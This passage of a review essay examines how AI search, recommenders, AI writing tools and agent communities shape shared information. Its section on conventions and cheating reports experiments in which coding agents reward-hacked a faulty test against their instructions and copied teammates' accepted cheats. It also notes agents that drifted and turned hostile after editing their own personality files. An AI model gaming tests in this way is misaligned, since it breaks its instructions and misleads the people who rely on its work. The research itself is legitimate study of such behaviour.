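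The experiment used no ranking program, so neither source bias nor a preference for self-authored pages in search results could have caused the convergence. By the last rounds, however, about 90% of the posts came from the models. The experiment also covered only one question and three small models, each of which read half of everything posted. Real AI search reads a tiny part of the web, and different companies' systems often read different parts, which should slow convergence between them.

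### Is convergence a bad thing?

For many questions, people want AI systems to agree. Axios gives the examples of who won the 2024 Super Bowl and what time a shop closes. If the answers to these questions varied, some would be wrong. Druck and Smith left such questions out because the answers should be identical. Wang and colleagues say that convergence is neither good nor bad in itself. Even on a question of taste, similar answers may reflect real agreement among critics.

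This is a good reply to anyone who always values variety, but it works only if the answers converge because of evidence. In the *Spiral of Silence* simulation, wrong answers to factual questions became as stable as right ones. The Twitch question is an even clearer case, because Druck and Smith ran that simulation nine times from the same starting point and a different set of streamers survived each time. If the answers had been converging on the best streamers, or on the balance of opinion in the original pages, roughly the same streamers should have survived in all nine runs.

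## How do recommendation and AI writing tools feed back into what is written?

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, articles or products to show each user. People respond to what they see, the platform trains the system on their responses, and writers produce more of whatever was popular. This loop can make a common framing more common without any new evidence. AI writing tools can have a similar effect by shifting many people's posts in the same direction. Most of the evidence for both effects comes from mathematical models and simulations, and studies of real platforms have had mixed results on whether recommenders narrow what people see.

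### When popularity feeds on itself

Suppose 55% of the articles on a subject use one framing and 45% use another. A recommender gives each framing exposure in proportion to its share raised to a power k, and writers then divide the next round of articles in proportion to exposure. If the first framing has share s, its next share is

s′ = s^k / [s^k + (1 − s)^k]

| Exponent k | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 7 rounds |
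|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 55% | 54.0% | 53.2% | 52.6% | 51.1% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 55% | 57.5% | 61.1% | 66.3% | 96.9% |

With an exponent of 1, only chance can move the shares. With a higher exponent, whichever framing is ahead gains ground, even if readers like both equally. If the second framing had started with 55%, it would have won instead. Sampling drift can therefore create a small lead, which the recommender then enlarges. Text from outside the loop can prevent this, but with an exponent of 1.5, evenly split outside text would have to make up more than a third of every round to keep the two framings level.

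The exponent of 1.5 is invented, but there are theoretical reasons to expect one above 1. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses recommenders built on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and finds that they can give popular items more than proportional exposure. It also finds that retraining on choices the system has already influenced can narrow its recommendations, and that rarely chosen items can disappear first. The paper does not measure the size of either effect on a working platform.

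### Predictions that change what they predict

Testing a recommender's accuracy may not reveal this kind of change, because the recommender influences the behaviour it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if acting on it can change the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

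Suppose 60% of readers would choose the more reassuring of two articles if a platform displayed both equally. The platform forecasts this percentage, and the higher the forecast, the more prominently it displays the reassuring article. Each point of forecast above 50% adds 0.2 points to the percentage of readers who choose that article, so a forecast of 60% leads 62% to choose it. After retraining, the forecast rises to 62% and the result to 62.4%. With further retraining, both soon settle at 62.5%.

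Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. If D(θ) is the data that results from using a model with parameters θ, a stable model θ* satisfies

θ* = the θ that minimises the average error on D(θ*)

They proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. "Stable" here means only that retraining leaves the model unchanged. An even split between the two framings in the earlier example is stable in this sense, even though the slightest imbalance would grow with an exponent of 1.5.

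The stable forecast of 62.5% exactly matches what readers now do, so it would pass an accuracy test, even though the platform itself moved readers from 60%. It does not, however, have the lowest average squared error. A forecast of 66.7% would lead 63.3% of readers to choose the reassuring article, so it would be slightly too high, but the average squared error would fall from 0.2344 to 0.2333 because lopsided choices are easier to predict. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, note that stable models can be far from optimal by this standard and develop methods for finding the optimum. That optimum is best only for the forecaster, and a platform that pursued it could benefit from making its readers more predictable.

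### Do recommenders make people more alike?

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) ran an influential early simulation in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They gave 100 simulated users fixed tastes and added ten new items at every step. When they trained a recommender only once, users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity that ideal recommendations would produce. When they retrained it at every step on all the choices so far, users' choices kept becoming more alike, but users got no more benefit from them. Users whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's also tended to benefit less.

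Recommendations can also change users' tastes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a simulated user became a little more interested in an item after clicking on it and less interested after ignoring it. Four of the five recommenders tested soon narrowed both their recommendations and the user's strongest interests to about five items. Recommenders given the user's exact interests narrowed them fastest. Even random recommendations eventually produced extreme interests, though slowly. The only sure way to prevent this was to add new items steadily, so that the system never had to keep showing the same ones.

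Recommenders can also make each person's consumption more varied while concentrating overall consumption on fewer items. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of choices based on Amazon purchases and on listening records from the music service Last.fm, retraining the recommenders monthly and varying how often people followed the recommendations. People who followed them more often generally had more varied consumption, especially in music. But on Amazon, purchases as a whole became more concentrated. With one system, a measure of how unequally purchases were spread across products rose from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everyone did, where 1 is the most unequal. Both effects can occur together if a recommender introduces everyone to the same few new products.

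Over the two simulated years, each person's choices became less varied no matter how often people followed the recommendations, even if they never did, so recommendations cannot be the only cause. Simulated people who chose for themselves drew 80% of their options from generally popular items and their own past choices, which probably built some narrowing into the experiment.

Studies of real users have found mixed effects. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2016 study that linked online services to more political polarisation but also to more exposure to the side people liked less. They also cite research on Facebook in which people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. Barlacchi and colleagues mention a large 2023 experiment that found no short-term effect of filter bubbles on political attitudes, and other work that found narrower listening or more exposure to extreme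 content. These results are good reason to reject the claim that recommenders always narrow what people see, but they are weaker evidence against slow drift, because field studies usually cover short periods and measure individuals rather than the whole body of text.

### When AI systems are the audience and the authors

On some platforms, recommenders now learn from the responses of AI agents. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) studied Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents can post. The researchers used nine weeks of activity to try to predict which forums each agent would join in the tenth. Ten recommendations based only on popularity included an average of 2.3% of the forums an agent later joined. No other method was clearly better, and the methods that built a profile of each agent did worse. The agents' descriptions of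 themselves were nearly useless for prediction.

Even the best methods missed almost everything, so this is better evidence that agents' individual tastes were hard to detect than that agents reliably follow the crowd. If a platform for people trained its recommender on many responses like these, the system might learn a lot about what is popular and little about what different people want. Li and colleagues say agents may contaminate training data this way, but they did not measure it.

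AI-written items can enter the same loop. *Source Echo Chamber* (2024) describes how they appear first among the items on offer, then in users' histories, and finally in the recommender's training data. People may use AI to polish their product reviews, and *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that platforms can also generate reviews themselves and choose the tone.

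Saving effort is another reason for writers to use AI. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) simulated creators who could make something themselves or use an AI model to save effort. Without extra payment for original work, all the content appeared to come from AI, and it served people with unusual tastes poorly. Payments brought many creators back to original work, particularly for those audiences. How much AI accounts post can matter too. *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) simulated AI accounts that posted more often, adapted faster and had more influence over the recommender, and they received 80% to 95% of views. The researchers gave them these advantages, so the result is not a forecast.

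Writers also respond to what chatbots cite. Marketers did something similar with search engines in the 1990s, when they hid popular search terms in their pages to rank higher. Axios reports that some companies now pay Reddit users to post about their products so that chatbots will recommend them. A results page might list ten links, while a chatbot may recommend only three products, so a small difference in how often sources mention a product could determine whether it appears at all. This would work like a high exponent in the framing example. If writers then copy the style and claims of the cited pages, chatbots will have more pages like these to draw on for later answers. Nobody seems to have measured this whole loop.

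### What if everyone has the same editor?

AI writing tools can change shared information without ranking anything. Language models learn what is common across a population, and a study summarised by UCLA Anderson Review suggests that their output may be closer to the population's average preferences than to the user's. Axios reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found a similar pattern, in which individuals had stronger ideas with ChatGPT's help but groups using it converged on similar ones.

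Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether this kind of help also shifts writing in a political direction. They asked nine language models to write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, working from human-written text and preserving its voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers then scored the stance of the human and AI versions from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The main analysis included only edits that stayed on the author's side of the question, since people would probably reject an edit that reversed their view.

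All the models introduced biases. When Google's Gemma 3 edited Twitter posts to improve them, it made them more favourable to feminism, legal abortion and every other topic tested except atheism. Models from different companies had largely similar biases, so switching to a competitor's tool would often not help. A model's stated opinions only moderately predicted how it would edit. For instance, the models' answers favoured atheism, but their edits tended to move posts against it. Software measured these shifts, and human readers might not notice some of them.

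To find out how such edits could add up, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of social influence. Each person repeatedly forms an opinion by giving weight λ to their original view and weight 1 − λ to the views they see in other people's posts. Before anyone sees a post, AI moves it part of the way towards a point ν that it treats as neutral. An opinion x becomes mx + (1 − m)ν. If everyone has the same λ and the same total influence on others, the average opinion eventually shifts by

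(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × the average effect of one edit

Suppose opinions run from 0 to 100 and average 50, the AI's neutral point is 70, and each edit moves a post 5% of the way there. A single edit moves the average post by one point. If people give 20% weight to their original views, the average opinion rises by 0.8 points after one round, 1.4 after two and 1.9 after three, and it levels off at 3.3. The effect accumulates because people write their next posts from opinions that earlier edits have shifted, and AI edits those posts too.

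People's attachment to their original views stops the drift. If they give those views 50% weight, the final shift is slightly less than one point. If they give them no weight, the average ends up at the AI's neutral point of 70, even if each edit is small. Similarly, in the theory of iterated learning, chains of learners end up at their shared prior.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated opinions about abortion on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% using Gemma 3 to edit every post. The eventual shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the average effect of one edit. That was the largest ratio in any setting, and a ratio can be high partly because the single-edit effect is small. The simulation assumes that these users accept every edit and that no outside events affect anyone's opinion.

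Experiments with people make parts of this mechanism more plausible. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI. Readers judged the writers to be more opinionated, competent and positive when they had used AI. Writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. Readers also found AI writing more persuasive when it distorted more. Asking people to approve each edit may therefore be a weak safeguard.

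AI can also affect how people read posts. X has an "Explain this post" feature that uses the model Grok to add context. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated it with X's published instructions and tested it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's statements agreed with the posts opposing abortion rights more often than with those supporting them, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed an instruction to be "truthful and based" and to challenge mainstream narratives. The posts dated from 2016 and covered one subject, so the result may not apply to Grok's explanations in general.

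A bias of this kind only partly fits the definition of slow drift, because one sentence in a company's instructions could account for the change in a commons, even though no single post would. X could remove that sentence in minutes, but a bias shared by many companies' models has no such simple fix.

### Will people keep finding things out?

AI help can also reduce the supply of new knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built an economic model in which good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to know how bonds work and how much risk they should take. People learn about both through the same effort, and some of what they learn adds to the general knowledge everyone can use.

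In this model, AI gives people advice about their own situations, so they put less effort into learning. This choice is sensible for each person, and their decisions improve at first. But nobody takes into account that less learning leaves less general knowledge for others. As that knowledge shrinks, effort becomes less rewarding, and people learn even less. If people cut their effort readily enough and the AI advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero.

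People in the model can therefore be worse off with very accurate AI than with moderately accurate AI. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators could limit the precision of AI advice. Users would get less precise advice immediately, while the long-term benefit would depend on the model being right. Improving how people share their discoveries looks like a safer policy, since in the model it always improves welfare and makes collapse less likely.

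The complete loss of general knowledge also depends on AI contributing none of its own. When Acemoglu and colleagues allow AI systems to generate some new knowledge, some general knowledge remains even in the collapsed state. How bad that state would be depends on how well AI can replace human investigation, which probably varies by subject. For example, an AI system can test a program by running it, but it cannot find out what a restaurant's food tastes like unless somebody eats there.

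Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that human contributions are already falling in some places. Activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, has declined as people have turned to AI tools. People also read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These declines fit the model's prediction about effort, but they don't show how much new knowledge has been lost, because the sites may have already answered some of the questions that people no longer post.

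## What changes when agents rewrite and answer one another?

When language models repeatedly rewrite a text, it gets shorter, loses its attributions and moves towards moderate confidence. The agents seem to change much less. Studies of a social network for AI agents found almost no sign that agents adapted to one another, yet agents working on a shared programming task readily copied a teammate's cheating. The text in an agent's context while it writes probably explains much of the difference.

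### Passing a text along a chain

Psychologists have long studied rumours with transmission chains, in which each person retells what the previous person told them, as in the children's game of telephone. As people retell a claim, they tend to simplify it, express less doubt about it and lose track of where it came from. Acerbi and Stubbersfield applied this method to language models in *Large Language Models Show Human-Like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments* (2023). Liu cites their work as evidence that models also preserve some kinds of content better than others when they summarise repeatedly.

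*Lost Before Translation* describes chains of 100 steps. At each step, a fresh copy of the model Gemini 3.0 Flash received the previous copy's message, but not the original text, and was told to share the important parts with the next AI agent. At the end of the chain, the model wrote a version for a human reader. The researchers ran 100 chains for most of the texts.

One text was an invented 195-word news article about a town renovating its libraries, in which the researchers had marked 26 details. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 details remained and the article had shrunk to about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The town's name remained in every chain, but quotations, percentages and hedges such as "likely to increase" usually disappeared within a few steps. The original named a councillor who had voted against the project and warned of cost overruns. Only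 1% of people who read the final version could identify him.

But the test of readers may not represent all the chains. About 88% of those readers knew what share of residents supported the project, even though percentages were among the details least likely to survive. They may have read a version that kept more of the percentages than most did.

To study confidence, the researchers wrote ten short texts making similar claims about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The originals ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a 0-to-10 confidence scale. After 100 steps, the averages for all ten were around 4.4, within 0.6 points of each other. The cautious texts had become more confident and the boldest ones less so, much as the theory of iterated learning would predict for models that share a prior. These chains stopped at moderate confidence, unlike the invented drug example,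 where a tentative result became a flat assurance. Moderate confidence would still mislead readers if the evidence for a claim were much weaker or stronger than the tone suggests.

Attribution weakened in a different way. A text about data privacy presented three viewpoints, each introduced as something that some people believe. After 100 steps, the texts retained fewer than one of the three on average, judging by keywords. Words such as "framework" and "pillars" had become more common, and only 59% of the texts still mentioned that each option had drawbacks. The texts now listed factors to manage instead of describing a disagreement between people. Advocacy increased only slightly, so a check for one-sidedness would have found little wrong.

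Persuasive arguments can also displace weaker ones in the same text. When a text contained four arguments about a policy, the two more persuasive ones kept 25% of their key content on average and the two weaker ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against the policy survived about equally well. When each argument went through its own chain, the gap between strong and weak ones nearly vanished. This selection happens within a single text because a model asked for the important parts has to choose between the arguments.

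In another test, one new instruction changed the tone of a post more than 100 repetitions of the old one. The post was by someone anxious about changing jobs, and after 100 steps, 96% of the versions still read mainly as anxious. When the model then rewrote those versions for a human reader, the figure fell to 27%, and most of the others read as hopeful.

One reason to be careful with all these results is that an instruction to share the important parts is a request to shorten, and much of the lost detail comes from the model following that instruction. An agent told to correct a wiki page against its sources would probably lose less detail. The experiments also used only one model, and no agent could go back to the original, which agents on the web can often do.

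### Repeating a claim without endorsing it

Dropping attributions can make a claim look more settled than it is. Keeping them can cause a different problem, because a sentence that begins "some say" still passes the claim on to the next writer. Liu's experiment with recycled articles distinguishes whether an article contains a false claim from what position it takes on that claim.

One of Liu's twelve facts was the location of a NASA briefing about Mars in September 2015. The briefing took place in Washington, but the false account put it in Houston.

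| What an article might say | Contains the false claim | Endorses it | Rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The briefing took place in Washington. | No | No | No |
| The briefing took place in Houston. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Posts that place the briefing in Houston are wrong. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most posts say Houston, but others say Washington. | Yes | No | No |

Neither the first article nor the last endorses the false claim, but a model that reads the last one could repeat "Houston" in its own article, with or without the qualification.

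For each fact, versions of GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi each ran a separate community of two writers for five rounds, producing 768 articles in all. Of the twelve slots in each writer's input, six held the false account, two held the true one and two held background. From the third round, the remaining two held either recycled articles or outside material in their place, most of it also false.

In the last round, 92 of the 96 articles written with recycled material contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 of the 96 written without recycled material. But fewer of the articles written with recycled material endorsed the claim (14, compared with 22).

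The rise of 7.29 percentage points in articles that included the false claim is better supported than the fall of 8.33 points in endorsement. The 95% interval for the rise is about 2 to 14 points. The interval for endorsement runs from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 6, so the true effect could be zero. Kimi accounted for six of the seven additional articles, partly because the other three models included the false claim nearly every time even without recycling. DeepSeek's endorsements rose from three to six, despite the overall fall.

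The NASA case shows the pattern most clearly. Without recycling, six of the eight final articles mentioned Houston without rejecting it, and two endorsed it. With recycling, all eight mentioned it and none endorsed it. A typical sentence was "Most community posts place the event in Houston". This accurately described the writer's sources, since six of the eight standing accounts said Houston. But all six repeated the same altered excerpt, so the model kept the error going even though it had summarised its input fairly.

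Liu then tested whether removing the false detail would help. In articles that mentioned the claim without taking a position, Liu replaced the detail with a vague phrase, so "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". Everything else stayed the same, including the length. Two models wrote new articles from either the edited or the original versions.

For the twelve facts, the edit made almost no difference. In the first run, 35 of 48 new articles contained the false claim without rejecting it when the models worked from the originals, and 36 of 48 did when they worked from the edited versions. In the second run, the count was 36 for both. One model working from the edited NASA articles repeated the same sentence about Houston.

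This is probably because the false account still made up half of every writer's input, so removing it from one or two articles left many copies. The result is weak evidence about how much harm "some say" does by itself. A better test would use more than twelve facts, supply the false account only in the first round, and count how many rounds it lasted.

### Do agents on Moltbook influence one another?

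Agents in a real community can choose what to read, whom to answer and what to ignore. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, is the largest place to observe this. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined roughly the site's first twelve days, in which agents wrote 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments. The researchers converted each post into a list of numbers, as neural rankers do, to measure how similar the posts were in meaning.

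The researchers found no sign that agents learned from votes. They divided each agent's posts into groups of ten and compared the next ten posts with the three highest-scoring and the three lowest-scoring posts in each group. The next posts resembled the popular posts no more than the unpopular ones, and shuffling the scores at random gave practically the same result. Commenting on a post had no visible effect either. An agent's next 20 posts were no closer in meaning to that post than its previous 20 had been. Agents also did not move towards the average of the whole site.

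These findings count against the idea that agents drift together simply because they interact a lot. They are weaker evidence about drift in the facts that agents pass on, because an average over 10 or 20 posts mainly reflects an agent's subjects and general wording. If an agent read another's post and began writing "rare" instead of "two of 400", the measure would hardly change. Twelve days is also a short time in which to detect gradual change.

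A longer study did find some communities becoming more uniform, but apparently not because their members changed. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed Moltbook for 100 days and analysed 42 of its forums. Posts became significantly more similar in meaning in 12 forums and significantly less similar in eight. The site as a whole grew more varied, and the forums' vocabularies became less alike.

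Agents active in at least ten of the 18 calendar weeks the data covered did not become significantly more alike in any of the converging forums. The convergence seems to have come from which agents joined and which stayed. Newcomers' first posts were already closer to the typical post in their chosen forum than to the typical post in a random other forum (0.47 compared with 0.34, where 1 means identical). Agents whose posts were typical of their forum stayed active for an average of 3.7 weeks, and the others for 3.4. Typical posts also received more votes.

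Some of this is unsurprising, because an agent that writes about cryptocurrency will post in a cryptocurrency forum, where its first post will resemble the others. The agents' public profiles explained only about 6% of the variation in how well newcomers fitted, but the researchers could not see the private instructions that owners had given their agents. The difference in how long agents stayed was about two days. Still, the two studies fit together well. Agents may not learn anything from votes, but if votes decide which posts others see, the forum's visible content can change through selection, without any transmission bias, while every member keeps writing as before.

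The agents may keep their habits partly because each has a personality file, which its software loads at the start of every session. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a week-long experiment with 13 such agents on Moltbook. Four agents used the same model but had different files, and their average message ranged from 9 words, for a reserved character called Oracle, to 261 words, for one called Explainer. Changing the model while keeping the standard file made less difference, with averages from 92 to 216 words.

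The comparison somewhat overstates the file's effect, because the regular prompt told the personality agents to follow the file, while the prompt used to compare models didn't mention it. Each setting also had only one agent. But a gap between 9 and 261 words is unlikely to be due to chance. The file may also explain the inertia on Moltbook, since an agent rereads its owner's instructions in every session but may read another agent's post only once.

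### Conventions and cheating

Agents can converge when a task gives them a reason to. According to Li, Han and colleagues, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) showed that language model agents that interact repeatedly can form shared conventions without anyone coordinating them. Earlier research had found the same in people and in much simpler simulated agents.

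Suppose agents meet in pairs and succeed only if both use the same name for an object. Once one name is slightly more common, an agent does better by using it, which makes it more common still. If every agent also slightly prefers the same name, that preference could decide which name wins, even if it is too weak to notice when testing an agent alone. The group would then have a strong bias although its members had only weak ones. Such a change need not be gradual, and in one of the earlier simulations the population switched sharply from confusion to consensus.

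*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating can spread between agents in a similar way. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code specially to pass the tests and told them to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

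In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submitted code. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated in different situations. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with an empty record | 33% |
| Record contained only honest work | 4% |
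| Record contained a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Record contained an accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Record contained a cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The 33% is high because the instructions to teams included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When team members with an empty record worked without the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. Simply describing how the code would be checked was apparently enough to suggest that cheating was allowed.

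Vaid gives two explanations for the copying, and both probably apply. The "accepted" label suggested that cheating was allowed, which is why changing only the label changed the result so much. The cheat also showed agents a method that worked, which helps explain why many copied it even after a reviewer had rejected it. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for duplicated text would not have detected the spread.

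Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and set up one agent in each network to cheat. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. Warnings were much less effective when the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record. In one team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat had that label, compared with 20% if it had none.

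The spread of cheating depended on both the problem and the model. On the second problem used in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any experiment that included it, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments, including all the networks, used only GPT-5.6 Luna.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the behaviour spread within a few rounds, so most of this was not slow drift. The experiments are still useful here because they isolate one way that an agent's output changes another's, with no change to either model's parameters.

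### Why copying was strong in one setting and weak in the other

The honest solution to the problem Vaid's agents were given failed the test, and a teammate's cheat offered a way to pass. Moltbook agents usually have nothing similar to gain from writing like their neighbours. Votes matter to an agent only if its training or instructions make it seek them.

The studies also measured different things. Vaid counted one specific act on the same problem, soon after the agent could have read the example. The Moltbook researchers measured the average meaning of many later posts, on whatever subjects the agent chose. By then, the post that might have influenced the agent could have been gone from its input. A Moltbook agent might copy a claim faithfully in a reply and show no trace of it in its next 20 posts.

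Two of Vaid's follow-up experiments support this explanation. In one, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, but the earlier cheat was still in their conversation. About 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. In the other, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, and the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the influence disappeared when the agent could not read the example itself.

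If that is right, inertia in agents does not guarantee that what they write together will stay stable. An agent can keep the same personality for months and still pass on errors from a page it is asked to summarise. In the invented drug example, agents did not need to learn anything for this to happen, only to read the previous page.

### Errors in shared and long-term memory

Memory can keep a text in an agent's input long after the agent first read or wrote it, so a brief influence might become a lasting one. The imaginary mailing list in the AI Village is an error that survived in shared files, but it was a single accident, not a measurement of how errors accumulate. Vaid's experiment with notes is closer to a controlled test, and it found little transfer. However, those notes passed between agents only once, and a team's memory might pass through hundreds of agents. Vaid calls it an open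 problem whether an accepted cheat would have lasting effects if it entered a shared memory.

Agents use what others leave in shared places. According to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), researchers found about 18,000 posts by agents attributed to OpenAI, mostly on one public wiki, where agents reused one another's answers.

Even a single agent's memory can work like a transmission chain. Wilson and colleagues' agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which compresses older material into a summary when a session grows too long for the model's input. An agent that runs for months may be working from a summary of a summary. If those summaries lose hedges and sources as quickly as the library article did, the agent could become more confident in its old findings without checking anything. None of these studies measured that effect. Wilson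 and colleagues recorded when compression happened, but only because it might disturb their other results.

It isn't clear how much the agents on Moltbook remember. Li, Li and Zhou list the site as one whose agents have their own memory, but Li, Han and colleagues write that the agents don't appear to have any explicit memory of their past. OpenClaw gives each agent a memory file, but owners can set it up differently, so both descriptions may be true of some agents.

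The instruction files that seem to keep Moltbook agents steady can also change. Wilson and colleagues did not let their agents edit their own personality files, because in documented cases agents with that permission drifted in personality and sometimes became hostile. An agent that rewrites its instructions will read the new version at the start of every later session, so even a small edit could influence it repeatedly in a way that another agent's post does not.

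## How does an unsupported claim come to look well sourced?

*Lost Before Translation* found that hedges and attributions are among the first things lost when AI agents pass a text along. An unsupported claim can also gain apparent support through citation laundering, in which later texts repeat the claim and cite one another. Here is a made-up example.

1. An AI-written blog post suggests, without a source, that some patients may sleep better on a certain drug.
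2. An agent compiling a list of the drug's benefits reads the post and writes, "The drug improves sleep."
3. A writer for a health magazine finds the list, repeats the claim and links to it.
4. An editor adds the claim to a wiki article and cites the magazine. The blogger then updates the original post with a link to the wiki.

Every link works and leads to a page containing the claim, but the chain never leads back to a measurement of any patient's sleep. The magazine matters most, because the wiki's editors would probably have rejected the blog as a source. Keeping the qualifier might not have stopped the process, since claims that writers only attributed to others also survived in Liu's experiment.

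If thousands of writers each start a few chains like this one, the shared information as a whole can come to look better supported than it is, and no single deletion would change that. One such chain is not slow drift, because deleting the blog post would have prevented everything that followed.

### Circular reporting on Wikipedia

Unsupported claims came to look well sourced this way long before chatbots. On Wikipedia, this is called circular reporting. A newspaper repeats an unsourced statement from a Wikipedia article, and an editor later cites the newspaper as proof of the statement.

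Eric Randall described a well-known case in the New Yorker in 2014. In July 2008, an American student named Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that people also called it the "Brazilian aardvark". Breves had made the name up. It later appeared in the Independent, the Daily Mail and a book published by the University of Chicago, and the Wikipedia article eventually cited a 2010 Telegraph piece as evidence for it.

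By then the claim was arguably true, because repetition had led people to start using the nickname. A claim that a drug improves sleep can't become true this way.

Randall could reconstruct the case because Wikipedia keeps a dated copy of every edit, and a search found no use of the name before Breves added it. A chatbot's answer usually leaves no such public record. If someone pastes an answer into an article, later readers may have no way to tell that the claim began with the chatbot.

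### Five copies mistaken for five sources

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. A source that triples the odds brings them to 3 to 9, or 25%. Five independent sources of the same quality would triple the odds five times, to 243 to 9, or 96%. If four of the five copied the first, the chance is still 25% and the claim is probably false, but a reader who misses the copying will be 96% sure of it.

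Real sources often fall between these extremes. Five journalists who interview the same witness are not independent, but they aren't copies either, since one may catch something another misheard. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for such cases. If k sources have normally distributed errors with the same variance, and the correlation between any two sources' errors is ρ, together they are worth

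k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent sources. The table applies this to five sources that all support the claim equally strongly.

| Correlation between sources' errors | Independent sources that the five are worth | Reader's belief should rise from 10% to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 25% |

Adding more sources helps little when they are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, even a million sources provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, which would bring the reader's confidence in the claim to 50%.

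### Correlation neglect, persuasion bias and cascades

Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to allow for shared origins. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for it by paying people to estimate an unknown number from several reports. One group received independent reports. In the other group, most of the reports partly repeated the same signal, and participants had enough information to correct for this. Participants scored 0 if they corrected fully and 1 if they treated the reports as independent. The median score was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 with independent ones.

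Higher stakes barely helped, with a median of 0.65. But when Enke and Zimmermann made the task simpler, the median fell to zero, although individuals still varied widely. Many people can evidently discount copies when the overlap is easy to see. Overlap is rarely easy to see on the web, because an article that repeats another often doesn't link to it.

People can also discount correlated signals too much. In experiments reported in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019), participants gave too little weight to weakly correlated signals and too much to moderately or strongly correlated ones.

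Failing to account for repetition affects whose views prevail in a group as well as how confident its members are. Suppose two laboratories measure a drug's effect equally well and get 10 and 20. A reader finds the first figure in the laboratory's report and in two reviews based on it, but finds the second figure only once. If the reader averages all four figures, the result is 12.5 instead of 15, the average of the two measurements. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this error persuasion bias and show that it makes a person's influence depend on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. In AI search, a page that often ranks near the top is well connected in this sense because it shapes many of the answers that people then republish.

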